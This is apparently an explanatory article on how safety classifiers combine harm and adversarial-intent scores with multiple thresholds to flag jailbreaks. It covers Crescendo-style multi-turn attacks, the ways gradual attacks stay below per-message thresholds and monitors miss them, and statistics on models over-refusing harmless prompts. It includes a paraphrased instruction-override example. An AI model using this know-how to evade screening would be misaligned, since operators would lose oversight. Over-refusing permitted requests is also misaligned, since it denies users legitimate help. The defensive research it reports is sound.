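# Multi-threshold decision rules for flagging adversarial prompts in safety classifiers

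## What safety classifiers score, and why a single threshold misses some attacks

A safety classifier, also called a guard model, scores or labels a prompt, a response or a whole conversation for safety. Companies that run chatbots use these classifiers alongside the main language model to screen what users type and what the chatbot is about to reply. Many classifiers give harm-category scores, which rate how likely the text is to fall under a named kind of harm, such as violence or self-harm. A classifier can also give an adversarial-intent score, which rates how likely the text is to be a jailbreak (an attempt to get round the model's safeguards), whatever its subject.

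A safety classifier's threshold is the value a score must reach for the system to act. The simplest systems compare one score with one threshold. A multi-threshold decision rule uses several thresholds, so it can flag a prompt with moderate harm and intent scores even when neither score would be enough alone. The reason for this added complexity is that some attacks stay below a single threshold, especially those that unfold over several messages.

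### Scores, thresholds and errors

*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) gives the basic rule. The classifier estimates p, the probability that a conversation is a jailbreak, and the system flags the conversation if p ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold between 0 and 1. The paper adds that the label "jailbreak" means different things in different datasets. Some use it for attempts by the user, while others use it only when the attempt succeeded and the model produced the forbidden content.

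Any threshold produces two kinds of error. Take an invented batch of 1,000 prompts, of which 100 are attacks:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless prompts | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The 45 flagged harmless prompts are false positives, so the false positive rate is 45 out of 900, or 5%. The 20 missed attacks are false negatives, so the false negative rate is 20%. Recall is the share of attacks caught, which is one minus the false negative rate, or 80%. Precision is the share of flags that were right, here 80 out of 125, or 64%. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R), and is high only when both are high. Here it is 0.71.

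Raising the threshold cuts false positives but lets more attacks through. Precision also depends on how common attacks are. If only 1% of prompts were attacks, the same classifier at the same threshold would flag 800 attacks and 4,950 harmless prompts in every 100,000, so its precision would drop from 64% to about 14%. A published F1 is therefore hard to apply to live traffic, where attacks are probably much rarer than in a test set. The classifier that Hu and colleagues built reached 95.90% precision, 92.10% recall and an F1 of 0.9394 on 14,038 conversations.

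### Adversarial intent is not the same as harm

Whether a prompt asks for something harmful is separate from whether it uses tricks, and two datasets from 2024 distinguish these properties. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak, a set of about 262,000 prompts with matching responses that covers all four combinations in the grid below. The examples are paraphrased from the dataset, and the counts are of its training prompts.

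| | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain** | Asks for a list of undercover agents now working abroad (50,050) | Asks how to avoid bacteria when preparing raw sushi (50,050) |
| **In jailbreak form** | Asks for a named patient's therapy records, under cover of a memory research project (82,728) | Asks why left-handed people might face bias at work, wrapped in code words and an instruction to ignore earlier rules (78,706) |

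The researchers labelled each prompt according to how they made it. A language model wrote the plain prompts, and an automatic procedure then rewrote both harmful and harmless ones using two to seven jailbreak tactics taken from real chat logs. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) used the same procedure for much of its set of 92,000 labelled examples. Three people judged each item in the test portion, and their agreement on whether a prompt was harmful was only moderate (a Fleiss kappa of 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement). Some of a classifier's apparent errors are therefore on prompts that people also disagree about.

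Classifiers had the most trouble with the bottom row of the grid. Rao and colleagues measured how well several of them recognised harmful prompts. The F1 of Llama-Guard2, an open guard model from Meta, fell from 85.6% on plain prompts to 46.1% on jailbreak prompts. GPT-4, which they prompted to act as a classifier, fell from 93.4% to 81.6%, and their own model, WildGuard, from 91.7% to 85.5%. These are 2024 models, but the direction of the effect is easy to understand, because the disguise hides the harm and lowers the harm score when it matters most. An adversarial-intent score might make up for that by reacting to the disguise itself. Rao and colleagues sorted their data on both axes, but WildGuard does not provide such a score. It outputs only whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal.

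A classifier that reacts to disguise alone will also flag harmless prompts in jailbreak form, the lower right-hand cell. *WildTeaming at Scale* reports a related problem in versions of a chat model trained on different parts of WildJailbreak. The version trained on all four kinds of prompt refused 1.6% of harmless prompts in jailbreak form, while the version trained only on the harmful kinds refused 54.4%. The second version had a slightly lower attack success rate (the share of attempts that obtain the harmful content), at 0.2% against 1.7%, but that is a small gain for so much over-refusal, or refusal of harmless requests. The experiment tested a chat model's own refusals, not a separate classifier, but a classifier whose training data left out the same cell could well learn the same shortcut and treat the style of a jailbreak as proof of harm.

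### Attacks that take several messages

A multi-turn jailbreak, unlike the single-prompt attacks described so far, spreads a harmful request over several messages, each of which may look acceptable. According to *MT-JailBench* (2026), the accumulated context steers the model towards an unsafe response. The attack exploits a chatbot's ability to remember earlier messages and use them to interpret new ones, which is part of what makes chatbots useful.

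The best-known example is Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) described and automated in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. A Crescendo conversation starts innocuously and escalates in small steps that build on the model's own replies. The researchers argued that input filters can deal with older jailbreaks once they are known, because those prompts tend to contain recognisably malicious text, whereas Crescendo's messages contain none. In a mild test case about profanity, the open model Llama-2 70b had a 36.2% chance of complying with a message sent alone, and a 99.99% chance when another harmless message came before it. Across 50 harmful tasks, with ten runs each, the automated attack succeeded in 56.2% of runs against GPT-4 and 82.6% against Gemini Pro, both leading models at the time.

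Later in 2024, Li, Han and colleagues published *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, for which they hired experienced red teamers (people who look for ways past a model's safeguards) to attack four defences built on the same small Llama 3 model. Each had up to 30 minutes per harmful behaviour. Human reviewers and then GPT-4o checked the apparent successes. The red teamers succeeded on between 51.7% and 87.9% of 240 behaviours, depending on the defence. On the three defences that Li and colleagues could also attack automatically, the best single-message method succeeded 5.4%, 5.8% and 35.0% of the time. About 92% of the successful human attacks on these behaviours took more than one turn. The published dataset, Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, holds 2,912 prompts in 537 conversations, and many later tests use it.

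Li and colleagues concluded that defences built and tested against single messages do not carry over to conversations. However, all four defences changed the model itself, and no guard model screened the messages, so the attack success rates do not measure how often a safety classifier would miss an attack. The experiment also compared attacks by skilled people with automated attacks, so part of the gap may come from human ingenuity rather than the extra turns.

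Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, removed the second problem by sending the same disguised requests both as a single message and in pieces. Averaged over eight models, the two formats had similar success rates, 21.0% for single messages and 24.1% for split versions. But the results varied by model. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only in pieces and 8.3% only as one message. With GPT-3.5, more attacks worked only as one message than only in pieces, apparently because the weaker model often lost track of the split request. The sample was small (382 labelled cases, each run once), so the exact percentages deserve little weight. More recently, *MultiBreak* (2026) compared single prompts with conversations built around the same harmful aims, and again found that the conversations exposed more weaknesses.

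### Why a threshold on each message fails

Suppose a system scores each message separately and flags the conversation as soon as one score reaches the threshold τ. This is equivalent to comparing the highest score so far with τ. If τ is 0.7 and the four messages of a gradual attack score 0.15, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.55, the highest score is 0.55 and the system doesn't flag the conversation. The rule doesn't account for rising scores or for several moderately high ones, so an attacker who can keep each message below τ can continue indefinitely.

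Lowering the threshold to, say, 0.5 would catch this attack at its fourth message. But the lower threshold would apply to every message from every user, and a false flag becomes more likely as a conversation gets longer. If 2% of harmless messages score above it, and the errors are independent, about 18% of harmless ten-message conversations will trigger at least one flag. An attacker can also respond by taking smaller steps.

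Adding an adversarial-intent score does not by itself solve the problem of gradual attacks. Each message in such an attack may name no harm and use none of the role-play or coded language typical of jailbreak prompts, so, taken alone, it correctly scores low on both harm and intent. The intent score can help only if the scorer reads the conversation so far or the system carries scores forward from turn to turn.

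### Scoring a message and scoring a conversation

A turn-level score depends on one message, while a conversation-level score depends on that message and everything before it. In the notation of Hu and colleagues, the classifier computes after each turn t the probability p_t that the conversation is a jailbreak, given turns 1 to t, and the system raises an alert at the first turn where p_t ≥ τ. A system can also score each message separately and combine the results, for instance in a running total, which takes less computation than scoring the whole conversation at every turn.

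According to *Conf-Guard* (2026), most classifiers handle a single turn and cannot use the conversation history. One reason to work this way is to save computation. Hu and colleagues calculate that a standard network that reads a 24-turn conversation as one text, with 256 tokens (word fragments) per turn, must make nearly 38 million pairwise comparisons in every layer.

Carrying scores forward takes little compute, but it requires each message in an attack to raise the score at least slightly. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* with a detector called GradSafe. GradSafe pairs the prompt with a compliant opening such as "Sure", computes how the target model's parameters would shift to make that opening likelier, and compares the shift with a typical pattern for unsafe prompts. Against 149 successful Crescendo attacks, scoring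 each user message separately and keeping the highest score gave a ROC-AUC of 0.50. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation, so 0.50 is no better than guessing. If an attack's messages score like ordinary chat, a running total of those scores won't distinguish the two.

The detector still performed poorly when given more history. On Crescendo, it ranked the attacks below harmless conversations when it scored longer windows of messages. On the human-written attacks, too, single messages worked best and the full history did worse. Sheta and colleagues attribute this to harmless turns diluting a sparse signal, though it may also be partly because those attacks include direct requests and other tactics that a single message can reveal. With a different target model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the order reversed and the full history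 worked best, but no setting was much better than chance.

Gibbs and colleagues found something similar with guardrails that use a language model as the judge. NeMo Guardrails running on GPT-3.5 let through 45.5% of split attacks when given each message alone, and 62.2% when given the whole conversation. On GPT-4 it let none through, but it flagged 96.1% of entirely harmless conversations in the same coded format. Their own simpler judge, also on GPT-4, blocked every attack and flagged 2.1% of those conversations, so a capable model with suitable instructions could use the history. Even that judge flagged 35.7% of harmless conversations that contained alarming words.

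*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) suggests why conversation history can mislead a classifier. The researchers trained small classifiers to tell harmful from harmless replies using a model's internal activity. These were at least 99.7% accurate on unseen single-turn examples. The researchers then applied them to the final, harmful reply in five successful Crescendo conversations, giving the model progressively more of the preceding conversation. Although the reply stayed the same, the share of it classified as harmful tended to fall as the history grew, usually dropping sharply as soon as one earlier exchange was included. Five conversations are a small sample, but the pattern fits the other results: a scorer needs access to the conversation to catch a gradual attack, and that access is not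 enough if the scorer was trained only on single messages.

Training on whole conversations appears to help. Hu and colleagues built a classifier that encodes each turn separately, then uses a second network to compare the turns and refer back to particular words. On their benchmark, its F1 score was 0.07 higher than that of Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest alternative they tried, and its false positive rate was half as high.

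Even a scorer of this kind cannot classify some conversations reliably from the user's messages alone. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *One Turn Too Late* that the same series of innocent-looking questions can come from a curious person or an attacker. They therefore want the monitor to read the model's next reply before the user receives it, and to block at the first turn where that reply would complete what an attacker needs. The danger can depend on whether the model answers in general terms or supplies the missing details.

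## How the scores are combined into a rule

A decision rule takes the scores for a message or a conversation and returns an action, usually to flag it or to let it pass. Let a be the adversarial-intent score and h the highest harm-category score, both between 0 and 1. If a classifier gives a prompt 0.2 for violence, 0.1 for self-harm and 0.4 for weapons, h is 0.4. As before, τ stands for a threshold. These are the main forms a rule can take:

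| Form | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold on the maximum | max(a, h) ≥ τ | The higher of the two scores reaches a shared threshold |
| Override rule | h ≥ τ_h or a ≥ τ_a | Either score reaches its own threshold |
| Separate thresholds per category | h_i ≥ τ_i for any category i | Any harm score reaches the threshold for its category |
| Joint condition | a ≥ τ_a and h ≥ τ_h | Both scores reach their thresholds |
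| Falling harm threshold | h ≥ τ(a), where τ(a) drops as a rises | The more a prompt looks like an attack, the less evidence of harm the rule requires |
| Weighted sum | w·a + (1 − w)·h ≥ τ | A weighted average of the scores reaches a threshold |
| Uncertain band | τ_low ≤ s < τ_high | A second, costlier check decides cases where a score s is neither low nor high |
| Tiers | Several conditions, each with its own action | For example, review at moderate scores and block at high ones |

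On a square chart with a along the bottom and h up the side, an override rule flags everything outside a rectangle in the bottom left corner. A joint condition flags only a rectangle in the top right corner, and a weighted sum flags everything above a sloping line.

### When one high score is enough

Applying one threshold τ to the maximum of the two scores is the same as using an override rule with τ as the threshold for both, because the maximum reaches τ exactly when at least one score does. Separate thresholds let the operator treat the scores differently. An intent score of 0.7 may be weaker evidence than a harm score of 0.7, especially if the two come from different classifiers, and an operator may want a higher threshold for acting on suspicious wording alone.

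DuoGuard, a small open guard model, combines its category scores by taking the maximum. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, trained it to give a separate probability for each of twelve categories. Eleven are kinds of harm, such as violent crimes, privacy and indiscriminate weapons. The twelfth is jailbreak prompts, so the adversarial-intent score is included alongside the harm scores. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *DuoGuard*, the model by default flags a text if any of the twelve probabilities is above 0.5, and the overall risk score is the highest of the twelve.

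Deng and colleagues trained DuoGuard to treat each category as a separate yes-or-no question, so a prompt can score 0.9 for both jailbreak and weapons. If the probabilities had to sum to 1, a jailbreak score of 0.6 would limit every other category to at most 0.4. DuoGuard also returns all twelve probabilities, so a developer could replace the maximum with a joint condition, such as requiring high scores for both jailbreak and weapons, without retraining the model.

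On six English test sets, DuoGuard's F1 averaged 74.9%, against 63.4% for Llama Guard 3, a Meta model sixteen times its size. DuoGuard's F1 on individual sets ranged from 48.5% to 91.7%. Its false positive rate also varied widely at the same threshold. According to Mozilla.ai's *DuoGuard* page, the model flagged 1.1% of prompts in NotInject, 2.8% in XSTest and 24.2% in OR-Bench, three sets of harmless prompts that resemble attacks or harmful requests.

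DuoGuard did not detect attacks reliably, even with a jailbreak category. It caught 47.3% of a sample from Gandalf, a game in which players try to make a model ignore its instructions. On another set of such attacks its F1 was 0.475, although its training data included examples from the same source. Deng and colleagues did not test the model without the jailbreak category, so it is unclear how many of its correct flags depend on that category.

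DuoGuard applies the same threshold, 0.5, to every category. With separate thresholds, an operator could, for example, flag possible child sexual exploitation at 0.3 and specialised advice only at 0.8. Missing the first is far worse, and harmless questions about medicine or law are common. But someone would have to choose and maintain twelve thresholds, some for categories with few test examples. GLiGuard, another guard model, also relies on override rules.

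### When both scores have to be raised

With thresholds of 0.7 for harm and 0.9 for intent, an override rule passes a prompt that scores 0.69 and 0.89, just as it passes one that scores zero on both. A joint condition catches the first prompt because it uses lower thresholds. Both scores must reach them, so a prompt that is only oddly worded or only about a dark subject still passes.

A joint condition can't replace the override rule, however, because some harmful requests use no tricks. *AprielGuard* (2025), from ServiceNow's SLAM Lab, describes a guard model with 8 billion parameters that labels each text as safe or unsafe and, separately, as adversarial or non-adversarial. A rule that flagged only texts labeled both unsafe and adversarial would miss a plain question about how to make a bomb, which is unsafe but non-adversarial. Flagging texts with either label would catch that question,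 but it would also needlessly flag an instruction to ignore everything above and reply "Hello", which is adversarial but safe.

The model outputs two labels, so an operator can join them with "and" or "or", but can't require a moderate level of both without access to the probabilities behind them.

AprielGuard caught 89% of unsafe content and 92% of adversarial content in the paper's public benchmarks, with a false positive rate of 11% for each label. In the same comparison, Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small Meta classifier built to spot attacks, caught 77% of adversarial content but only 2% of unsafe content. Llama Guard 3, built to spot harm, caught 68% of unsafe content and 37% of adversarial content. The two labels therefore seem to capture different things. But *AprielGuard* measures them on different test sets, so its figures can't show how often a rule that combined them would be wrong.

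The training data may also matter for such a rule. Of about 328,000 training examples, roughly 93,000 were adversarial, and only about 21,000 of those (6% of all examples) were safe. An override rule is most likely to make mistakes on these safe but adversarial cases. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, a chat model trained without such examples refused too often.

In a conversation, AprielGuard judges safety on the assistant's reply and adversarial behaviour on the user's message. A rule that required both labels could therefore be applied only after the chatbot had written its reply. Such a rule would suit Shen and colleagues' proposal to check each reply before the user receives it, but it could not stop the attack at the input.

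### An invented example

All the scores and thresholds in this example are invented. A system flags a conversation if at least one of these conditions holds:

- h is at least 0.7
- a is at least 0.9
- a is at least 0.6 while h is at least 0.3

A user gradually steers a chatbot towards harmful instructions over five turns. After each turn, a classifier scores the conversation so far:

| Turn | h | a | h ≥ 0.7 | a ≥ 0.9 | a ≥ 0.6 and h ≥ 0.3 |
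|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 | No | No | No |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.35 | No | No | No |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.55 | No | No | No |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.70 | No | No | **Yes** |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.80 | No | No | **Yes** |

The joint condition flags the conversation at turn 4. At turn 3 the harm score has just reached 0.30, but the intent score is still 0.05 below its threshold. Without the joint condition, the attack would have passed at all five turns.

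Three harmless users then talk to the same chatbot. The first plays an elaborate fantasy character, which looks like a jailbreak but involves little harm (a = 0.75, h = 0.10). The second, a security student, asks directly how malware spreads (a = 0.20, h = 0.40). Both pass because each has only one raised score. The third, a crime novelist, asks the chatbot to explain a murder in the voice of the killer (a = 0.65, h = 0.35). The system wrongly flags the novelist because the fictional frame raises a and the violent subject raises h.

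Raising the intent threshold in the joint condition from 0.6 to 0.7 would stop the rule from flagging the novelist and still catch the attack at turn 4. But the attack scores exactly 0.70 at that turn, so the joint condition would miss it there if the threshold were any higher, and another novelist might score 0.72, which is above the new threshold.

The designer also has to decide whether both scores must be high in the same turn. Suppose the fantasy player drops the character and later asks about a medieval battle, so that a falls to 0.20 while h rises to 0.35. A rule that uses only the current scores lets this pass. A rule that uses the highest value of each score so far combines the earlier a of 0.75 with the new h of 0.35 and flags the conversation. The second rule would catch an attacker who sets up a persona first and makes the request several turns later, but a user's earlier behaviour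 would also count against them for the rest of the conversation.

### Lowering the harm threshold or adding the scores

Two of the three conditions above are equivalent to the simplest version of a harm threshold that falls when a is high. If the threshold is normally 0.7 and drops to 0.3 once a reaches 0.6, the system flags a prompt when h is at least 0.7, or when a is at least 0.6 and h is at least 0.3.

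This version has a sharp edge. When a moves from 0.59 to 0.60, the harm threshold drops by 0.4 at once, so a trivial change of wording can decide the outcome. The threshold can instead fall in a straight line, for instance:

τ(a) = 0.7 − 0.5a

The harm threshold is then 0.7 when there is no sign of an attack, 0.45 when a is 0.5 and 0.35 when a is 0.7. Adding 0.5a to both sides of h ≥ 0.7 − 0.5a gives h + 0.5a ≥ 0.7, a weighted sum with twice as much weight on harm as on intent. (Dividing both sides by 1.5 makes the weights add up to 1, as in the first table.) A falling threshold is therefore equivalent to an override plus a joint condition if it falls in one step, and to a weighted sum if it falls in a straight line.

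In a weighted sum, a high score can make up for a low one, but a low score can also keep a harmful prompt from being flagged. If the rule averages the two scores equally and flags at 0.52, a blunt request for bomb instructions with h at 0.95 and a at 0.05 averages 0.50 and is not flagged. The designer can prevent this by adding an override condition or by giving harm enough weight. The straight-line version above flags any prompt with h at 0.7 or more, whatever its intent score.

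Applied to the invented cases, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Attack | Fantasy player | Student | Novelist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h ≥ 0.7 | Never flags | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| max(a, h) > 0.5 | Flags at turn 3 | Flag | Pass | Flag |
| max(a, h) ≥ 0.8 | Flags at turn 5 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The three conditions in the example | Flags at turn 4 | Pass | Pass | Flag |
| h + 0.5a ≥ 0.7 | Flags at turn 4 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
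| (a + h) / 2 ≥ 0.52 | Flags at turn 4 | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The weighted sums perform best on these four cases, but thresholds that separate so few cases are easy to find when the scores are already known. The novelist scores 0.675 on the first sum, just under the threshold of 0.7. The plain maximum also makes no mistakes with a threshold of 0.8, though it flags the attack one turn later. Choosing between these rules requires scores from many real conversations.

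A weighted sum can combine signals other than intent and harm. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) gave three conversation signals weights of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20. The sum reached a ROC-AUC of only about 0.60, and they kept it as a diagnostic tool.

### Building a rule from smaller conditions

vLLM Semantic Router is open-source software that sends each incoming request to one of several language models and can also refuse it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Semantic Router*, describe how an operator defines named conditions, such as "the jailbreak score is at least 0.65" or "the subject is economics", and joins them with "and", "or" and "not". Since the operator can nest these to any depth, the software can express every form in the first table that depends only on which thresholds the scores have passed.

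One of the software's example policies uses two jailbreak rules. The strict rule has a threshold of 0.4 and checks the full conversation history, while the standard rule has a threshold of 0.65 and checks only the latest message. The software blocks a request if the strict rule fires and the subject is economics, or if the standard rule fires on any subject. The first part is a joint condition, but it combines the intent score with a subject label instead of a harm score. The policy also resembles a falling threshold with the roles reversed, because a sensitive subject lowers the intent score needed to block a request. The resemblance is loose because the two rules check different text, and a message can score differently when its history is included.

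Liu and colleagues also describe a second jailbreak detector, aimed at multi-turn attacks. It holds two lists of example messages, one of known jailbreak phrases and one of ordinary requests. For each user message m, the software computes

δ(m) = (similarity to the closest jailbreak example) − (similarity to the closest ordinary example)

and then takes the highest δ over all the user's messages. The rule fires if that value is at least 0.10. A message with similarities of 0.62 and 0.50, for instance, has a δ of 0.12 and triggers it. An operator can join this detector to the standard rule with "or", so that either can flag the conversation.

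The argument for this detector is that an attacker must send at least one openly adversarial message to steer the model, and the maximum score will catch that message wherever it appears. Crescendo attacks cast doubt on this because they need no such message. Sheta and colleagues, using a different detector, found the highest single-message score useless against them. Liu and colleagues list accumulating scores across turns as future work, and other researchers have proposed formulas for doing so.

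The software can also keep the scores as numbers instead of turning each into a yes or no. In this version, which comes from fuzzy logic, "and" takes the lowest score and "or" takes the highest. If a is 0.70 and h is 0.38, a joint condition has a value of 0.38 and an override rule has a value of 0.70. A system can rank these values or compare them with a threshold. However, the lower score alone determines the value of the joint condition, so raising a from 0.70 to 0.99 would leave it at 0.38.

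Extra conditions add almost no computing time. Liu and colleagues measured less than 0.1 milliseconds for ten rules with three conditions each, compared with medians of 15 to 60 milliseconds for the neural classifiers they timed. A more complex rule becomes slow or expensive mainly if it needs another classifier or needs a classifier to read more text. Their evaluation covers speed, memory use and routing, but not how many attacks the example rules catch.

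### Uncertain bands and graded actions

The rules so far return one of two results. A rule with an uncertain band has a third, which is to pass scores between two thresholds to a larger model or a human reviewer. The system is called a cascade when a classifier that needs little compute decides the clear cases and one that needs more decides the rest. Some companies use cascades in production.

Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models, has a similar band built into its labels, which are safe, controversial and unsafe. *AprielGuard* reports results for its 8-billion-parameter version with the middle label counted both ways:

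| "Controversial" counts as | Recall on unsafe content | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 87% | 9% |
| Unsafe | 94% | 18% |

The middle label therefore covered about 7% of the unsafe cases and 9% of the safe ones. A second check that sorted this group perfectly would have given the system 94% recall and a 9% false positive rate. It could not have done better, because the remaining errors were cases that Qwen3Guard had confidently mislabeled. An uncertain band helps only with cases that fall inside it, and the slow attack in the invented example might not reach the band until several turns in.

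A tiered rule assigns a different action to each level. In another example from Liu and colleagues, the router blocks requests with a jailbreak score of at least 0.9. If the score is between 0.4 and 0.9, the router adds a warning to the request's technical headers and lets it through. On the invented attack, this rule would attach a warning from turn 3 onwards and never block. The fantasy player's and the novelist's requests would get the same warning, but neither user would notice a difference. False alarms in the middle tier therefore do little harm, but the tier protects no one unless another part of the system acts on the warning.

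The company TypeSafe AI publishes a more elaborate set of tiers for Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities for questions written by the developer. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attack, Different Judge*, tested the company's strict policy. It asks four yes-or-no questions about each input, on jailbreaks, harmful requests, medical advice and self-harm, and one question about severity. The policy then works as follows:

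- If any of the four probabilities is at least 0.35, the input goes to review.
- If any is at least 0.70, the system blocks the input, or sends it to a support service in the case of self-harm.
- If the severity score is at least 2, an input that would have gone to review is blocked instead.

The last step lowers the probability needed for a block from 0.70 to 0.35 when the severity score is high. This change applies to the adversarial intent score, among others. For example, the system blocks an input with a jailbreak probability of 0.40 if its severity is 2 or more, and sends it to review if its severity is lower. The rule therefore combines intent and harm, but it only decides how the system treats an input it has already flagged.

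Under this policy, Jev flagged 27 of 100 harmless requests, counting review as a flag. The requests came from a benchmark that pairs harmful requests with harmless counterparts, so ordinary traffic would probably produce fewer false alarms. With only 100 requests, the true rate for this kind of prompt could be about nine percentage points higher or lower. The severity step did not affect this rate because it never flags an input that passes the four questions.

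Li, Huang and colleagues also gave the same questions and thresholds to five general-purpose language models, which flagged between 9% and 17% of the harmless requests. The rule was identical, so the difference came from the scores. Thresholds of 0.35 and 0.70 that suit one classifier may be far too low for another, so an operator who copies a published rule can't assume it will produce the same error rates.

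### Which forms have published results

DuoGuard reports test results for the maximum rule, Mishra and colleagues report them for the weighted sum, and the Jev evaluation reports them for a tiered rule. vLLM Semantic Router gives worked examples of override rules across several detectors, joint conditions with a subject label, and the warn-or-block tiers, but it doesn't give detection rates for them.

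A rule could flag a conversation when a and h are both moderately high, as in the invented example, or it could lower the harm threshold as adversarial intent rises. Both are best treated as design options, because DuoGuard's default rule, TypeSafe's policy and the router's example policies use neither to decide what to flag. Separate thresholds for each harm category are also a design option for DuoGuard, which by default uses the same threshold for all twelve.

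The published results provide little evidence about which form is best, because each usually comes from one classifier with one rule. A high F1 for DuoGuard could reflect good scores, a good rule or both. The Jev comparison applied the same rule to different classifiers, so it doesn't show what a joint condition adds. To measure that, researchers would need to apply several rules to the same scores and compare the attacks each rule misses at the same false positive rate.

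## What probability theory says about combining scores

The error rates of a combined rule depend on how accurate its tests are and how often they are wrong about the same prompts. Shared errors are easy to overlook because their frequency can't be calculated from each test's published recall and false positive rate.

### Error rates of override rules and joint conditions

Suppose an intent test, a ≥ τ_a, catches 60% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless prompts, and a harm test, h ≥ τ_h, catches 70% of attacks and flags 2% of harmless prompts. Suppose also that the tests' errors are independent both among attacks and among harmless prompts, so that within each group, an error by one test doesn't change the probability of an error by the other.

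An override rule misses an attack only when both tests miss it, which happens 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of the time, so its recall is 88%. It passes a harmless prompt only when both tests pass it, which happens 0.99 × 0.98 = 97.02% of the time, so its false positive rate is 2.98%. A joint condition flags 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of attacks and 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.02% of harmless prompts.

Barreno, Cardenas and Tygar (2007), in *Optimal ROC Curve for a Combination of Classifiers*, give the general formulas. With R for recall and F for the false positive rate, they are:

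| Rule | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Override | R_a + R_h − R_a·R_h | F_a + F_h − F_a·F_h |
| Joint condition | R_a·R_h | F_a·F_h |

Without independence, these formulas don't hold, but the error rates still have limits. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, the false positive rate of an override rule is never more than the sum of the two separate rates, and the recall of a joint condition is never less than the sum of the two recalls minus one. The other limits follow because an override rule flags at least as much as either test alone, and a joint condition flags at most as much.

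| | If errors are independent | Whatever the dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Override recall | 88% | 70% to 100% |
| Override false positive rate | 2.98% | 2% to 3% |
| Joint recall | 42% | 30% to 60% |
| Joint false positive rate | 0.02% | 0% to 1% |

An operator can therefore trust the estimate of 3% false positives for the override rule without knowing how the scores depend on each other. The 0.02% estimate for the joint condition is much less reliable, since dependence could make the true rate fifty times higher.

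### When the tests make the same mistakes

Let m_a and m_h be the two miss rates, and let ρ be the correlation between the tests' misses among attacks. The share of attacks that both tests miss is then

m_a·m_h + ρ·√(m_a(1 − m_a)·m_h(1 − m_h))

In the example, a correlation of 0.5 raises the share of attacks that both tests miss from 12% to 0.12 + 0.5 × 0.22 = 23%. The same formula gives the share of harmless prompts that both tests flag, with false positive rates in place of miss rates. The table uses the same correlation for attacks and harmless prompts, although the two can differ.

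| Correlation | Override recall | Override false positives | Joint recall | Joint false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 2.98% | 42% | 0.02% |
| 0.2 | 84% | 2.70% | 46% | 0.30% |
| 0.5 | 77% | 2.28% | 53% | 0.72% |

At a correlation of 0.5, adding the intent test to the harm test raises recall by 7 percentage points instead of 18. The joint condition catches more attacks than before, but it also flags 36 times as many harmless prompts, which defeats much of its purpose.

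Real detectors can be strongly correlated. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested systems that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as deleting a database. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions they should have blocked. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but they did so 5.2% of the time. Pairing judges from different companies made little difference.

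A set of 174 hand-written text patterns combined better with a judge. Together they missed 1.3% of the actions, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. Yang could not establish that the errors were independent, and no attacker was adapting to the system. The patterns also missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in a collection they were not written for, so a detector can differ from the one it is paired with and still perform poorly.

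Repeated medical tests have the same problem. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) examines a bowel cancer test that patients took twice, with a positive result on either test counting as positive. The first test found 9 of 10 cancers, so if the two tests' errors were independent, the pair would have a recall of 99%. But the second test missed the same cancer as the first, so recall stayed at 90%, while 48 more healthy people out of 1,299 received a false alarm. Ten cancers are too few for a precise estimate, but it is unsurprising that a test often misses the same case when repeated.

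An override rule can produce fewer false alarms than expected when the tests' false alarms are correlated. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, put seven safeguards around a small open model and gave it 100 harmless prompts. When each safeguard was tested separately, 60% of the prompts were refused under at least one of them, compared with 81% if the refusals had been independent. However, the model refused 83% when all seven ran together, because two of them changed the prompt or the way the model answered it. The formulas for override rules and joint conditions apply when every test scores the same text, but not when one safeguard alters what another receives.

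Intent and harm scores could be correlated in either direction. With disguised attacks, each test may catch what the other misses, so an override rule would do better than if the scores were independent. Gradual attacks can escape both tests, which would make the rule do worse. Violent fiction from harmless users can also set off both tests. Finding out how these effects balance requires running both tests on the same prompts.

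### The best rule for a given false positive rate

In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved a result that identifies the best way to combine any set of scores. It uses the likelihood ratio:

L(a, h) = (frequency of these scores among attacks) / (frequency of these scores among harmless prompts)

For continuous scores, the frequencies are probability densities. A ratio of 20 means a pair of scores is 20 times as common among attacks as among harmless prompts. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a rule that flags a prompt when L passes a cutoff has the highest possible recall for its false positive rate. To reach an exact rate, it may have to flag a random share of the prompts at the cutoff. The lemma does not require the scores to be independent.

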